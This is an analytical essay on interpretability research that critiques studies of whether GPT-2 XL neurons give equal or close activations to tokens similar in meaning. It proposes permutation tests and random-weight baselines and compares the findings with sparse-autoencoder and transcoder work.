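### Other ways to measure similarity

A text-embedding model is better suited to whole passages than to isolated fragments. Comparing its vectors for the passages in which a neuron activates would distinguish a hypothetical "had" from an ordinary one. But a 64-token passage contains 63 tokens besides the one with the activation, so two passages about football will have a high cosine similarity even if the neuron responds only to their commas. Comparing the neuron's input vectors for the two tokens in GPT-2 XL would avoid this, and the geometry of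 equal activation applies to those vectors directly. Their similarity still needs a baseline, and they represent what the model has computed so far, which need not match what a person would call meaning.

Human ratings come closest to the ordinary idea of similarity, if the instructions are clear. "Alcoholism" and "nicotine" are related because both involve addiction, but one is a condition and the other a substance. Raters asked how *similar* the words are should therefore give a lower score than raters asked how *related* they are. Raters can also complete a fragment that has a poor embedding. However, people could rate only a small sample, because the first two layers alone have 1,267,200 successive pairs (99 for each of 12,800 neurons).

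Language models can do this at a larger scale, for example by sorting a neuron's tokens into groups and naming each group. Sorting suits polysemantic neurons because the model can split a list of days and metals into two groups, whereas the list's average similarity would be low. But a language model asked to find groups will usually find some, even in a random list. Researchers should therefore run the same prompt on random tokens, and count the neuron's groups as evidence only if they are clearer than the random ones.

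Feldhus and Kopf (2025) survey work that uses language models to describe what a neuron or another part of a model responds to. Both also worked on PRISM, a 2025 method for parts that respond to several concepts. PRISM collects text passages with high activations, clusters them by their embeddings, and has a language model describe each cluster. It then scores how similar the descriptions are to one another by the cosine between their embeddings. Five descriptions that all mention days of the week indicate that the neuron responds to one concept, while a mixture of days, metals and commas indicates several. To score how well each description fits, PRISM has a language model write new texts that match it and checks whether they activate the neuron more than control texts do.

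PRISM scores the variety of a neuron's concepts with a cosine, which needs a baseline just as the cosine between tokens does. The score applies to the neuron as a whole, so using it for the present question would require checking whether passages in the same cluster have similar activations.

Intruder tests don't need a similarity scale. A judge, either a person or a language model, sees several examples that belong together and one from elsewhere, and has to pick the one that doesn't belong. The design sets the rate of correct answers expected by chance, so nobody has to decide whether a similarity score of 0.38 is low. With four tokens and one intruder, a judge who guesses will be right 20 per cent of the time. In 50 trials, that means 10 correct answers on average, and 16 or more only about 3 per cent of the time.

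The result depends on where the intruder comes from. If it is the only token with a capital letter, a judge can spot it without considering meaning, so it should resemble the others in spelling and frequency. To test equal activation, the other four tokens should have the same mean activation on a neuron, and the intruder should come from elsewhere in that neuron's top 100. A judge who does better than chance would then have found something that the tokens with equal activation share and the rest of the list does not. But if the neuron is polysemantic, the four tokens might be two days and two metals. Almost any intruder would then be hard to spot, even though each of the four is close in meaning to one of the others.

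## Comparing tokens with equal activation

If a neuron's activation closely tracked meaning, tokens next to each other in its activation ranking would be similar in meaning, and tokens with equal activation would be among the most similar. In October 2024, Pichat and colleagues tested both expectations on all 12,800 neurons in the first two layers of GPT-2 XL. They concluded that how close tokens are in activation is largely independent of how close they are in meaning. Their averages fit this conclusion, but their statistical tests would have given much the same results if tokens with similar activations had been somewhat more alike than other tokens.

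### Successive pairs and equal-activation pairs

The table gives the main results, measured with GPT-2 XL's own embeddings.

| Result | Layer 0 | Layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine of successive pairs | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Third quartile of successive pairs | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Equal-activation pairs per neuron | 47.25 | 35.31 |
| Mean cosine of equal-activation pairs | 0.375 | 0.406 |
| Neurons whose equal-activation mean is below their third quartile | 100% | 100% |
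| Successive pairs with very low cosines | 5.06% | 5.17% |
| Neurons that pass the distance test (explained below) | 80.72% | 78.94% |

A quarter of a neuron's 99 successive pairs have cosines above the third quartile. Pichat and colleagues count two mean activations as equal if they agree to two decimal places. Such pairs are common because 100 tokens share a fairly narrow range of activations. On neuron 0 of layer 0, for example, there are 45 of them, with activations between 1.63 and 2.45. (The paper's text calls 47.25 and 35.31 numbers of tokens, but its appendix counts pairs.)

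Equal-activation pairs are no more similar than other successive pairs. The average similarity of the other pairs, calculated from the table, is higher by roughly 0.01 to 0.02 in both layers. Almost no difference was expected, given the arithmetic of a neuron. But the comparison leaves out tokens far apart in activation, so it can't show whether tokens with closer activations are more similar.

Pichat and colleagues explain their results by polysemanticity. They propose that a neuron's category combines several sub-dimensions from neurons in the previous layer, and that two tokens can reach the same activation through different sub-dimensions. This is plausible, since very different inputs can give a neuron the same pre-activation. Layer 0 has no earlier neurons, so its sub-dimensions would have to come from the embeddings and the attention layer. But the study did not test this explanation,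 and polysemanticity alone would not produce the result, because a polysemantic neuron can respond to each kind of token at a different level of activation.

### Tests for low similarity

Pichat and colleagues first checked whether the cosines of successive pairs are low. They found that the average cosine is below 0.5 for significantly more than half of the neurons. But there is no reason to expect an even split around 0.5, whether or not activation is related to meaning, and without a baseline one can't tell whether an average of 0.38 is low.

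They then looked for "categorical discontinuity", their term for successive pairs with especially low cosines. Using Grubbs' test, which looks for values too extreme to belong to a bell curve, they found only 0.007 low outliers per neuron in layer 0 and 0.005 in layer 1. They acknowledge that this does not support their hypothesis, but note that the test is unreliable when the cosines don't follow a bell curve.

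They also used the interquartile range, the distance between the first and third quartiles, which does not assume a bell curve. By the usual rule, a value is a low outlier if it lies more than 1.5 times this range below the first quartile. They found about 0.15 low outliers per neuron in each layer, or one for every seven neurons, and call the phenomenon marginal. If the cosines followed a bell curve, about 0.35 per cent of them would be low outliers, or 0.35 per neuron with 99 pairs. Strikingly dissimilar neighbours are therefore less common in GPT-2 XL than they would be under a bell curve.

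Their next measure is less strict. They call a cosine low if it is within 10 per cent of the neuron's range from the neuron's minimum. In layer 0, the minimum averages 0.06 and the range 0.76, so a typical threshold is

0.06 + 0.1 × 0.76 = 0.136

By this definition, 5.06 per cent of successive pairs have low cosines. Pichat and colleagues compare this with 1 per cent, which they take to represent almost no low cosines, the result they would expect if activation and meaning were related. The difference is highly significant.

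A bell curve would also give far more than 1 per cent. With a mean of 0.38 and a standard deviation of 0.16, the threshold is

(0.136 − 0.38) / 0.16 = −1.525

or about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean. About 6.4 per cent of a bell curve lies below that point, which is more than the 5.06 per cent in the study. The calculation for layer 1 also gives about 6.4 per cent, compared with an observed 5.17 per cent.

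This calculation uses the study's minimum. The lowest of 99 values from a bell curve would usually be lower, about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean. With that minimum, the threshold would be about 2 standard deviations below the mean, and 2.3 per cent of the curve would fall below it. That is still more than twice the figure Pichat and colleagues used for comparison.

The share of low cosines can never be less than 1 per cent. Each neuron's threshold is calculated from its own minimum cosine and lies above it, so the lowest of the 99 pairs always counts as low, and one pair out of 99 is 1.01 per cent. The test therefore compares the observed share with the smallest share possible. If a neuron's successive pairs were all nearly synonymous, with cosines spread evenly between 0.90 and 1.00, the threshold would be 0.91 and about 10 per cent of the pairs would count as low.

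The three text-embedding models show a similar pattern. Their lowest cosines are much higher than GPT-2 XL's, but their shares of low cosines are larger, at 6.5 to 8.2 per cent in layer 0 and 7.6 to 10.3 per cent in layer 1. The share depends on how many cosines are close to the minimum, and hardly at all on how low the minimum is.

Pichat and colleagues also seem to have confused pairs with neurons when calculating significance. They report a chi-squared statistic of 1,064 for layer 0. This number results from treating 5.06 per cent as a share of 6,400 neurons, so that 324 neurons have the property when 64 would be expected. But the percentage refers to pairs. In their follow-up paper, they count 32,420 low pairs in layer 0, or about five per neuron.

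Even with a better threshold, finding tokens with similar activations but different meanings would be weak evidence against a link between activation and meaning, because some would exist even if the link were strong but imperfect. One would need to know whether pairs of tokens differ in meaning less often when their activations are similar than when they are not.

### Tests of equal activation

The other hypothesis is that tokens with equal activation are not the most similar ones on a neuron's list. In one test, Pichat and colleagues compare the mean cosine of a neuron's equal-activation pairs with the third quartile of the cosines of its successive pairs. The mean is lower in every neuron, and the difference is significant by t-test in 99.67 per cent of neurons in layer 0 and 95.66 per cent in layer 1.

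Almost any selection of pairs would pass this test. The third quartile in layer 0 is 0.48, which is 0.10 above the average successive pair. With 47 pairs and a standard deviation of 0.16, the standard error of the mean is

0.16 / √47 = 0.023

The third quartile is therefore more than four standard errors above the average. The mean of 47 randomly chosen pairs would be above 0.48 only about once in 100,000 tries, so all 6,400 neurons would most likely pass even if their pairs were random.

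The test rules out a strong relationship between equal activation and similar meaning. If equal activation almost guaranteed similar meaning, the equal-activation pairs would have had an average cosine similarity above 0.48 in many neurons. But nearly every neuron would still have passed the test if equal activation raised the average by 0.05, which would be a substantial effect.

The distance test has a different problem. Pichat and colleagues take the highest cosine among a neuron's successive pairs and subtract the cosine of its equal-activation pairs. A neuron passes if this gap exceeds the first quartile of its cosines. The gap averages 0.444 in layer 0, compared with a first quartile of 0.27, and about 81 per cent of neurons pass.

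But a gap between two cosines is a different kind of quantity from a cosine. If every cosine on a neuron rose by 0.25, the first quartile would also rise by 0.25, but the gaps would stay the same. A typical neuron in layer 0 would then fail, because its gap of 0.444 would be smaller than its first quartile of 0.52, even though no pair had become more or less similar relative to the others.

This resembles the effect of changing the embeddings, since the text-embedding models place all tokens closer together. Layer 0 has the highest cosine, first quartile and average gap in the table.

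| Embeddings | Highest cosine | First quartile | Average gap | Neurons passing, layer 0 | Neurons passing, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.444 | 80.72% | 78.94% |
| Alibaba | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.310 | 3.13% | 4.91% |
| Mixedbread | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.312 | 8.69% | 12.42% |
| WhereIsAI | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.320 | 15.36% | 21.95% |

With Alibaba's embeddings, a typical neuron could pass only if its equal-activation pairs had cosines below 0.36 (0.88 − 0.52). The least similar successive pair has a cosine of 0.42 on average, so even that pair would usually be too similar to pass.

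Pichat and colleagues also report the gap as a fraction of the neuron's range, which makes comparisons between embeddings fairer. In layer 0, this fraction is 0.58 for GPT-2 XL and between 0.66 and 0.69 for the text-embedding models. Relative to the range, equal-activation pairs are therefore further from the most similar pair with the text-embedding models than with GPT-2 XL, even though far fewer neurons pass the test for them.

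The most similar pair is also a demanding standard. The study's appendix lists this pair for eight neurons. In four of them, it is the same word with different capitalization or a preceding space, such as "Casino" and "casino", and in a fifth it is "listened" and "listen". Most pairs of different words will be far less similar. The average successive pair in layer 0 is 0.44 below the maximum, almost exactly the same as the average equal-activation pair.

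### What the later figures suggest

The October 2024 paper reports no baseline pairs. *Intra-neuronal attention within language models* (Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues, 2025) uses the same neurons and the same top-100 tokens, and some of its figures can partly substitute for a baseline.

For each neuron, the paper uses the third quartile of the cosines between all 4,950 possible pairs of its tokens. It doesn't report the average of this quartile across neurons, but we can calculate it from two figures it does report. In layer 0, the average cosine in the least activated quarter of the tokens is 0.3485, which is 0.1267 below the average third quartile, so the latter is about 0.475. The same calculation gives about 0.499 in layer 1.

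The third quartiles for successive pairs alone are 0.48 and 0.51, close to those for all 4,950 pairs. Few of the 4,950 pairs are successive, so the third quartile is almost the same whether or not the tokens are successive.

The 2025 paper also divides each neuron's tokens into four activation bands of 25 tokens and gives the average cosine similarity of all pairs within each band. The average over the four bands is 0.365 in layer 0 and 0.395 in layer 1. Successive pairs are more similar than these averages by about 0.02, and equal-activation pairs by about 0.01.

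These differences are small compared with the standard deviation of 0.16, and they may arise only because some neighbours are two forms of the same word. If one of a neuron's 47 equal-activation pairs had a cosine of 0.92 instead of 0.38, the mean would rise by 0.54 / 47, or about 0.011. One such pair per neuron would be enough to explain the whole difference for equal-activation pairs.

The later figures therefore support the conclusion of the 2024 study better than its own tests do. But these figures are averages over thousands of neurons, so a few hundred neurons with a strong relationship would hardly affect them, and a positive relationship in some neurons could cancel a negative one in others.

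### A permutation test

A permutation test would show whether a neuron's equal-activation pairs are more similar than chance would make them. It uses the same 100 tokens and the same activations, and changes only which token has which activation:

1. Calculate the mean cosine of the neuron's equal-activation pairs.
2. Shuffle the 100 activations among the 100 tokens at random.
3. Find the equal-activation pairs in the new ranking and calculate their mean cosine.
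4. Repeat the shuffling, for example 9,999 times.
5. Count the shuffles whose mean is at least as high as the real one, add 1, and divide by 10,000.

The result is a p-value. Adding 1 counts the real arrangement as one of the possible ones, so the p-value can never be zero.

Suppose a neuron's list has only four tokens. Monday and Friday have an activation of 2.00, and copper and zinc have 1.50. The cosine is 0.9 between the two days and between the two metals, but 0.5 between a day and a metal. The real equal-activation pairs therefore have a mean cosine of 0.9. Shuffling can pair the tokens in three ways. One reproduces the real pairs, and the other two pair days with metals and have a mean of 0.5. The average over all shuffles is 0.63, well below the real mean. But a third of the shuffles match the real mean, so four tokens are too few to rule out chance, whereas 100 are enough.

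Every token is equally likely to end up in any position, so the average over shuffles is the average cosine of all pairs on the list. If a direction shared by all the embeddings raises every cosine, it raises the real mean and the shuffled means alike, so the test is insensitive to it. The test also needs no cut-off for what counts as a low cosine.

It is important to shuffle activations among tokens, not cosines among pairs, because several equal-activation pairs often share a token. On neuron 0 of layer 0, for example, "Buch" forms one pair with "Mahar" and another with "Mahm". If the embedding of "Buch" is unusual, both cosines may be low, so they are not independent evidence. The t-test in the 2024 study assumes they are independent. Shuffling activations among tokens accounts for the dependence because it preserves the pattern of shared tokens.

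### Separating closeness from level

Even this test could be misleading, because equal-activation pairs are more common near the bottom of the top 100, where activations are closer together and more of them agree to two decimal places. On neuron 0 of layer 1, about three quarters of these pairs have activations below 0.70, although one pair has an activation of 1.20.

Successive pairs tend to be more similar at higher activations, as Pichat and colleagues found in their follow-up. Equal-activation pairs come mostly from the lower part of the list, where pairs are less similar, and this lowers their average similarity. That could explain why they are slightly less similar than the other successive pairs. It could also hide a small positive effect of closeness in activation in a test that shuffles activations over the whole list.

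The solution is to shuffle activations only among tokens with similar activations. For example, one could divide the 100 tokens into five bands of 20 by activation and shuffle within each band. A token with high activation would keep a high activation, and only the exact value would change. If the real equal-activation pairs were still more similar than the shuffled ones, their general level of activation would probably not explain the similarity.

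Bands can be too narrow or too wide. With only two tokens in each band, shuffling would only swap neighbours, so many of the same tokens would stay next to each other and the shuffled lists would be too similar to the real one to reveal a difference. With very wide bands, activation would vary too much within each band. It would be sensible to try several widths, and to place the boundaries so that tokens with equal activation stay in the same band.

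The same shuffles would work for other measures. Equal activation to two decimal places is a somewhat arbitrary criterion, particularly since the mean activations contain errors. One could instead calculate the rank correlation between the gap in activation and the cosine similarity over all 4,950 pairs. This would test closeness more directly because it would use tokens with very different activations as well as neighbours.

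### How small an effect the test could find

With 47 equal-activation pairs, the standard error for one neuron is about 0.023, so about 95 per cent of shuffled means should lie within 0.046 of their average. (With 35 pairs, as in layer 1, the standard error is 0.027.) An increase of 0.10 would be obvious on a single neuron, but an increase of 0.02 would usually go undetected. Detecting the smaller increase with 80 per cent probability would require about 500 pairs, many times more than a neuron has.

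Averaging across neurons would reveal much smaller effects. If the 6,400 neurons in a layer were independent, the standard error of their average difference would be 0.023 / √6,400, or about 0.0003. They are not fully independent, because the same tokens occur on many lists. A layer's lists have 640,000 places for 50,257 possible tokens, or about 13 places per token on average. This probably makes the true standard error larger, but an average effect of 0.01 should still be detectable.

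Testing each neuron separately also produces false positives. At the usual 5 per cent level, about 320 of 6,400 neurons would appear to have a relationship even if none did. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a case of this error. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had not corrected for the large number of comparisons. For GPT-2 XL, the simplest correction would divide 5 per cent by 6,400 and require a p-value below about 0.000008. This would take at least 127,999 shuffles per neuron, because with fewer shuffles even the smallest possible p-value would be above the threshold.

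*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends running the same analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights. When applied to probes, which are small classifiers used to read information from a network's activations, this comparison removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. Here, it would complement the permutation test, which shuffles a neuron's fixed list of 100 tokens to test whether their order matters. A neuron with random weights would produce a different list, showing how similar tokens are when an arbitrary direction selects them. If those tokens also had an average cosine of about 0.38, little of the similarity on GPT-2 XL's lists would be due to what its neurons had learned.

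### Replications and related work

The easily found follow-up studies are by Pichat and his colleagues and use the same two layers of GPT-2 XL. There may be an independent replication or published criticism of the 2024 tests, but none is prominent. In their 2025 paper, Pichat and colleagues restate their earlier conclusions more mildly, saying that tokens with similar activations are "not necessarily" the most similar in meaning.

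*Neurons Speak in Ranges*, a study by other researchers, reports that a neuron's activations for different concepts form distinct ranges with little overlap, in several language models and datasets. Tokens with equal activation should then usually belong to the same concept, which seems to conflict with the results for GPT-2 XL. But those researchers chose concepts first and measured the activations they produced, whereas Pichat and colleagues started from a neuron's strongest tokens, whatever those happened to be. Two concepts could have well-separated ranges on a neuron even if many tokens from other concepts fell within both.

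## Whether similarity rises at the highest activations

In November 2024, Pichat and colleagues used the same 12,800 neurons to test whether tokens with higher activation are more similar to one another. They found that similarity rises slightly with activation on average, which they call "categorical convergence". The rise is steepest among a neuron's 20 or so most strongly activating tokens.

### Similarity along the ranking

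They ranked each neuron's top-100 tokens from 1 (lowest mean activation) to 100 (highest), computed the cosine similarity between tokens at successive ranks, and averaged it at each rank over all the neurons in a layer. The average rises very slowly up to rank 40 and somewhat faster up to rank 80. It then climbs steeply, to about 0.48 in layer 0 and 0.55 in layer 1, compared with 0.38 and 0.42 over the whole list. The curves for the three text-embedding models have the same shape but rise less.

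They also compared the 21 successive pairs at the bottom of each list with the 21 at the top, and calculated Spearman's correlation between each pair's cosine and the activation of its first token. This correlation is 1 if the pairs have the same order by cosine as by activation, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Result | Layer 0 | Layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine of the 21 lowest pairs | 0.364 | 0.393 |
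| Mean cosine of the 21 highest pairs | 0.417 | 0.459 |
| Neurons whose highest pairs are more similar | 76% | 82% |
| Neurons with a significant difference | 30% | 37% |
| Mean Spearman correlation | 0.10 | 0.13 |

These relationships are weak. With a correlation of 0.10, activation rank accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in cosine rank. In layer 0, a randomly chosen high pair is more similar than a randomly chosen low pair from the same neuron about 58 per cent of the time.

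The low share of significant results doesn't mean that the other neurons have no rise. With 21 pairs in each group and a standard deviation of 0.16, the standard error of the difference is

0.16 × √(2/21) = 0.049

which is almost as large as the average rise in layer 0. If every neuron had exactly the average rise, only about 19 per cent of them would reach significance, and the highest pairs would be more similar in about 86 per cent. In the actual data, more neurons reach significance (30 per cent) but fewer have a rise at all (76 per cent). The size of the rise therefore probably varies between neurons, and some may have none. Part of this variation may be an artefact, however, because neighbouring pairs share a token and their cosines are not independent.

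Pairs of different forms of the same word could also produce a rise if they are more common near the top of the list. If these pairs have a cosine of 0.80, increasing their share of the highest pairs by 12 percentage points would be enough to raise the layer-0 average from 0.364 to 0.417.

But word forms alone are unlikely to explain the rise, because they would reduce the number of very dissimilar pairs by only about 12 per cent. Pichat and colleagues counted the pairs with cosines they classed as low in each quarter of the ranking. From the lowest quarter to the highest, the count falls by 32 per cent in layer 0 (from 9,040 to 6,152) and by 33 per cent in layer 1.

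### All pairs within an activation band

The rise appears in successive pairs and also in the averages over all pairs within each activation band reported in *Intra-neuronal attention within language models*.

| Activation band | Layer 0 | Layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 25 tokens | 0.349 | 0.375 |
| Second 25 | 0.354 | 0.383 |
| Third 25 | 0.364 | 0.396 |
| Highest 25 tokens | 0.393 | 0.426 |

Similarity increases at every step, and the last step accounts for about 60 per cent of the total increase in each layer. Even so, the 25 tokens with the highest activations are far from synonyms. Their average cosine exceeds the third quartile of all pairs on the list in only 2.4 per cent of neurons in layer 0 and 3.3 per cent in layer 1.

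The same paper also clusters the tokens by activation into four bands, which can differ in size. The averages rise from 0.389 to 0.467 in layer 0 and from 0.444 to 0.501 in layer 1. These results are harder to interpret because, in layer 1, even the lowest clustered band has a higher average than the highest quarter in the table, although both methods divide the same 100 tokens.

Very small bands might explain this if the averages include each token's cosine of 1 with itself. In a band of four tokens whose other cosines are all 0.35, including those values would raise the average from 0.35 to 0.51. The paper does not give the sizes of the bands. The quarters are safer to compare because each has 25 tokens, so any such inflation would be nearly the same in all of them.

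### Level of activation or closeness

Pichat and colleagues' curve compares pairs of neighbours in the activation ranking at increasing levels of activation. It therefore shows how similarity changes with the level of activation, although they sometimes describe it as showing that similarity grows with closeness in activation.

Neighbours at the top of the list are probably further apart in activation than neighbours at the bottom. The studies don't report the gap at each rank, but one can estimate it. For 614 neurons in layer 1, Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025), in *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons*, give a mean activation of 3.02 for the ten strongest tokens on the list and 1.38 for the ten weakest. Suppose activations thin out towards the top like the tail of an exponential distribution. The average gap after the k-th strongest token is then proportional to 1/k, and the two means imply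 a gap of about

0.51 / k

This gives an activation gap of 0.51 between the strongest token and the next, 0.01 halfway down the list and 0.005 at the bottom. The same model predicts about 33 equal-activation pairs per neuron, close to the 35.31 that the October 2024 study found in layer 1, so it seems a reasonable approximation. The most similar neighbours would then be about a hundred times as far apart in activation as those at the bottom. If closeness in activation were the main cause of similarity, similarity should fall towards the top of the list.

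Closeness could still have a small effect. The slight advantage of successive pairs over all pairs in the same band is present at both ends of the list, as a comparison of the groups of 21 successive pairs with the lowest and highest bands shows:

| Part of the list | Successive pairs | All pairs in the band |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, lowest | 0.364 | 0.349 |
| Layer 0, highest | 0.417 | 0.393 |
| Layer 1, lowest | 0.393 | 0.375 |
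| Layer 1, highest | 0.459 | 0.426 |

At the highest activations, this difference between successive pairs and all pairs could arise just because similarity rises steeply with activation, even if closeness in activation has no effect. Suppose half the tokens in a band have a cosine of 0.38 with one another, and the other half, at higher activations, have 0.48. If tokens from different halves have a cosine of 0.40, the average over all pairs is about 0.415. Successive pairs almost never combine the two halves, so their average is 0.43.

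The curve is nearly flat at the bottom, so this explanation works less well there. But a single pair of word forms with a cosine of 0.80 among the 21 lowest pairs would add about 0.02 to their average, enough to explain the difference. However, if the band averages include each token's cosine with itself, the true difference is about 0.025 larger than in the table. Merging different forms of the same word and then shuffling activations within narrow bands would show whether any effect of closeness remains.

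### An explanation from overlapping sub-categories

Pichat and colleagues explain the rise by extending their earlier account, in which a neuron combines several sub-dimensions, or sub-categories, from the previous layer. They add that a token with a very high activation belongs to several of these sub-categories at once, while a token with a lower activation belongs to only one. Few meanings fit several sub-categories, so the tokens with the highest activations are more alike.

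For example, suppose a neuron adds one unit of activation for metal things, one for tools and one for things found in a kitchen. "Copper", "paintbrush" and "apron" each get an activation of 1, for different reasons. "Whisk" and "ladle" get 3 because they meet all three conditions, and they are also close in meaning.

High activation does not require this kind of overlap, although Pichat and colleagues think it does "by the mathematical construction" of the neuron. A weighted sum can reach 3 through three contributions of 1 or through one contribution of 3. If "gold" scored 3 as a metal and "screwdriver" scored 3 as a tool, they would have the same activation as "whisk" without sharing a sub-category. Whether strong tokens usually combine several contributions is an empirical question.

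Another difficulty is that layer 0 has no earlier neurons, yet the difference between its highest and lowest pairs is 0.053, compared with 0.066 in layer 1. Sub-categories inherited from earlier neurons therefore can't be the whole explanation.

Pichat and colleagues also suggest that the strongest tokens are the neuron's prototypes in Rosch's sense. The ideal prototype would be an imaginary token that maximises the neuron's weighted sum. If inputs have a fixed length, its input vector points in the same direction as the neuron's weights. An input's similarity to this prototype then determines its pre-activation, so Rosch's link between similarity and category membership holds by definition. This does not establish how similar the strongest tokens' embeddings are to one another.

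### The May 2025 test

Pichat and colleagues tested the sub-category account on layer 1. For each neuron, they took the ten layer 0 neurons with the strongest connections to it. They treated the tokens in the top 100 of both the layer 1 neuron and one of these ten as a sub-category. They kept the 614 neurons, about a tenth of the layer, that had at least three sub-categories of six or more tokens and at least 40 different tokens across them.

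They then calculated each token's average cosine similarity with the tokens in each sub-category and averaged the results over the sub-categories. This score was 0.427 for the ten strongest tokens and 0.399 for the ten weakest. The strongest tokens scored higher in 78 per cent of the neurons, but the difference was significant in only 23 per cent.

A second analysis gave much higher numbers. For 612 neurons with exactly three sub-categories, the correlation between a token's rank and its closeness to each sub-category was between 0.78 and 0.85 by Kendall's tau, a measure of how often two orderings agree. But Pichat and colleagues calculated these correlations on an average neuron, which they made by averaging the scores of all the tokens at each rank.

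Averaging across neurons removes most of the variation within individual neurons. If the correlation between rank and closeness were only 0.10 in each neuron, and the rest were independent noise, averaging over 612 neurons would make the noise about 25 times smaller and raise the correlation to about 0.93. For normally distributed data, this corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.76. The high correlations therefore show that the average trend is very regular, but the relationship in a typical neuron could still be weak.

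The scores also don't show whether a token belongs to several sub-categories at once. A token with cosines of 0.70, 0.30 and 0.30 has a slightly higher average than one with 0.43, 0.43 and 0.43, although the first is close to only one sub-category. Tokens that belong to a sub-category may also score higher because the average includes their cosine of 1 with themselves. With three sub-categories of 14 tokens, this would add about 0.014 to a token's score for each sub-category it belongs to, which is half the difference between the strongest and weakest tokens.

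Most importantly, the test has no control groups. If a neuron's strongest tokens are more similar to the rest of its list, for whatever reason, they will also be closer to groups taken from that list. Comparing the results with those for random groups of the same size would show how much of the effect is specific to the supposed sub-categories.

The paper's third analysis has a similar problem. Using an average of 463 neurons with four sub-categories, Pichat and colleagues looked for the main patterns in the tokens' closeness scores. One pattern, in which tokens close to one sub-category tend to be close to all of them, accounted for 93.5 per cent of the variance. They interpret this as partial convergence of the sub-categories, but the same pattern would appear if some tokens' embeddings had high cosines with most other tokens.

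### What geometry predicts

Similarity could also rise with activation for a simpler reason, without sub-categories. If two tokens' input vectors are unrelated apart from their components along the neuron's weight vector, the expected cosine between them is c₁c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the inputs' cosines with the weight vector. Tokens that activate the neuron more strongly have higher cosines with the weight vector, so their inputs should be more similar.

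The rise in GPT-2 XL is consistent with this account if the inputs align closely enough with the weights. Suppose the parts of the inputs perpendicular to the weights have an average cosine of 0.35 with one another at every activation level. If the inputs' cosine with the weights rises from 0.14 for the weakest tokens to 0.31 for the strongest, the expected similarity rises from 0.363 to 0.412, nearly the same as the rise in layer 0.

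However, in the earlier example of a neuron with weights of length 1 and no bias, an activation of 3.0 corresponded to a cosine of only 0.075 between the input and the weights. The shared direction would then add less than 0.01 to the similarity between tokens, and the rest of the rise would have to come from something else the strongest tokens have in common. The studies also measured similarity between embeddings rather than between the neuron's inputs, which would probably weaken the effect further.

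The two explanations overlap more than they seem to. Suppose a neuron gives equal weight to three perpendicular directions, which represent metal, tool and kitchen. An input with only one of these properties has a cosine of 0.577 with the neuron's weights, so geometry predicts an average similarity of 0.577² = 0.333 between two such inputs. Each pair has a cosine of 1 if the inputs share a property and 0 if they don't. If the three properties are equally common, a third of the pairs share one, so the average is also 0.333. Two inputs with all three properties in equal measure have a cosine of 1 with the weights and with each other, as geometry also predicts.

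Average similarity therefore can't distinguish the explanations, so one would have to look at where each token's activation comes from. Because the residual stream is a sum, the neuron's pre-activation on each token can be split into contributions from the embedding, the attention layers and each layer-0 neuron. If the sub-category account is right, the tokens that most strongly activate a layer-1 neuron should have substantial contributions from several layer-0 neurons, and weaker tokens from fewer. Tokens with the same activation should also be more similar if the same earlier neurons contributed to it.

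The comparison with random weights would be useful here too. If similarity rose just as much towards the top of a random neuron's list, the rise would be little evidence of what the real neuron had learned. One could also remove each input's component along the neuron's weights and compare what remains. If the remainders became more similar at higher activations, the shared direction would not fully explain the rise. This result alone would not confirm the sub-category account, because the strongest tokens could all belong to one sub-category and the weaker ones to several.

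### Evidence from other models

Studies using other methods have also found that strong activations are easier to interpret. Pichat and colleagues cite *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) for the observation that many neurons seem to have one meaning at their highest activations but several at lower ones. Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, studied a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, one of which responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

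To find units with clearer meanings, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the neurons' activations as a combination of a few features from a much larger set. Their main analysis used 4,096 features. Results about these features don't automatically apply to neurons, because researchers train sparse autoencoders to separate the meanings that neurons mix.

Bricken and colleagues also explain why training can favour a neuron that responds equally to unrelated inputs. Suppose there are four equally common, unrelated kinds of input, each followed by a different token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on for the first kind only, the model predicts that case perfectly but must split its probability evenly among three tokens in the others. Its average loss, a measure of prediction error, is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If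 the neuron is on for two kinds, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The second arrangement predicts better, so training can produce a neuron whose highest activation occurs on two unrelated kinds of input.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, used an intruder test to study sparse-autoencoder features at different activation levels in SmolLM2, a small language model with 135 million parameters. Each test combined four texts from the same tenth of a feature's activation range with an intruder, a short text that didn't activate the feature.

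The human judges, who were the researchers themselves, were right 65 per cent of the time across 56 features, and 78 per cent of the time for the highest activations. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. Accuracy was lower for weak activations but still well above chance, and for the most interpretable features it stayed above 75 per cent at all activation levels. These features often keep a recognisable meaning at low activations, which is not how neurons are usually described.

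In a second version of the test, the intruder also activated the feature, but at a different level. This comes closer to testing whether texts with similar activations share something that other texts activating the feature lack. When four texts came from the highest tenth of activations and the intruder from the lowest, the language model acting as judge found the intruder 51 per cent of the time. When the four texts had low activations, the judge did no better than chance, whatever the intruder's level. When the four had low activations and the intruder a high one, accuracy was only about 13 per cent, perhaps because the intruder was the clearest example of what the others had in common.

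Paulo and Belrose also compared the texts with a small embedding model. Its embeddings barely distinguished activation levels, except for the highest tenth. They suspect the embeddings depended too much on the surrounding text and too little on the token that activated the feature.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) provides more direct evidence about neurons. It compares neurons in Google's Gemma 3 4B with features from transcoders, which are sparse replacements for feed-forward layers, by measuring how well a judge could tell apart examples from different units. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the examples came only from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from across the activation range. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that a neuron's broader activations form several groups, each of them coherent.

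They also found that some transcoder features closely match individual neurons. In the layer they examined, a typical one is active about a third as often as its neuron, and the neuron's activation alone predicts very accurately when the feature is active. The feature seems to cover only the upper part of the neuron's range.

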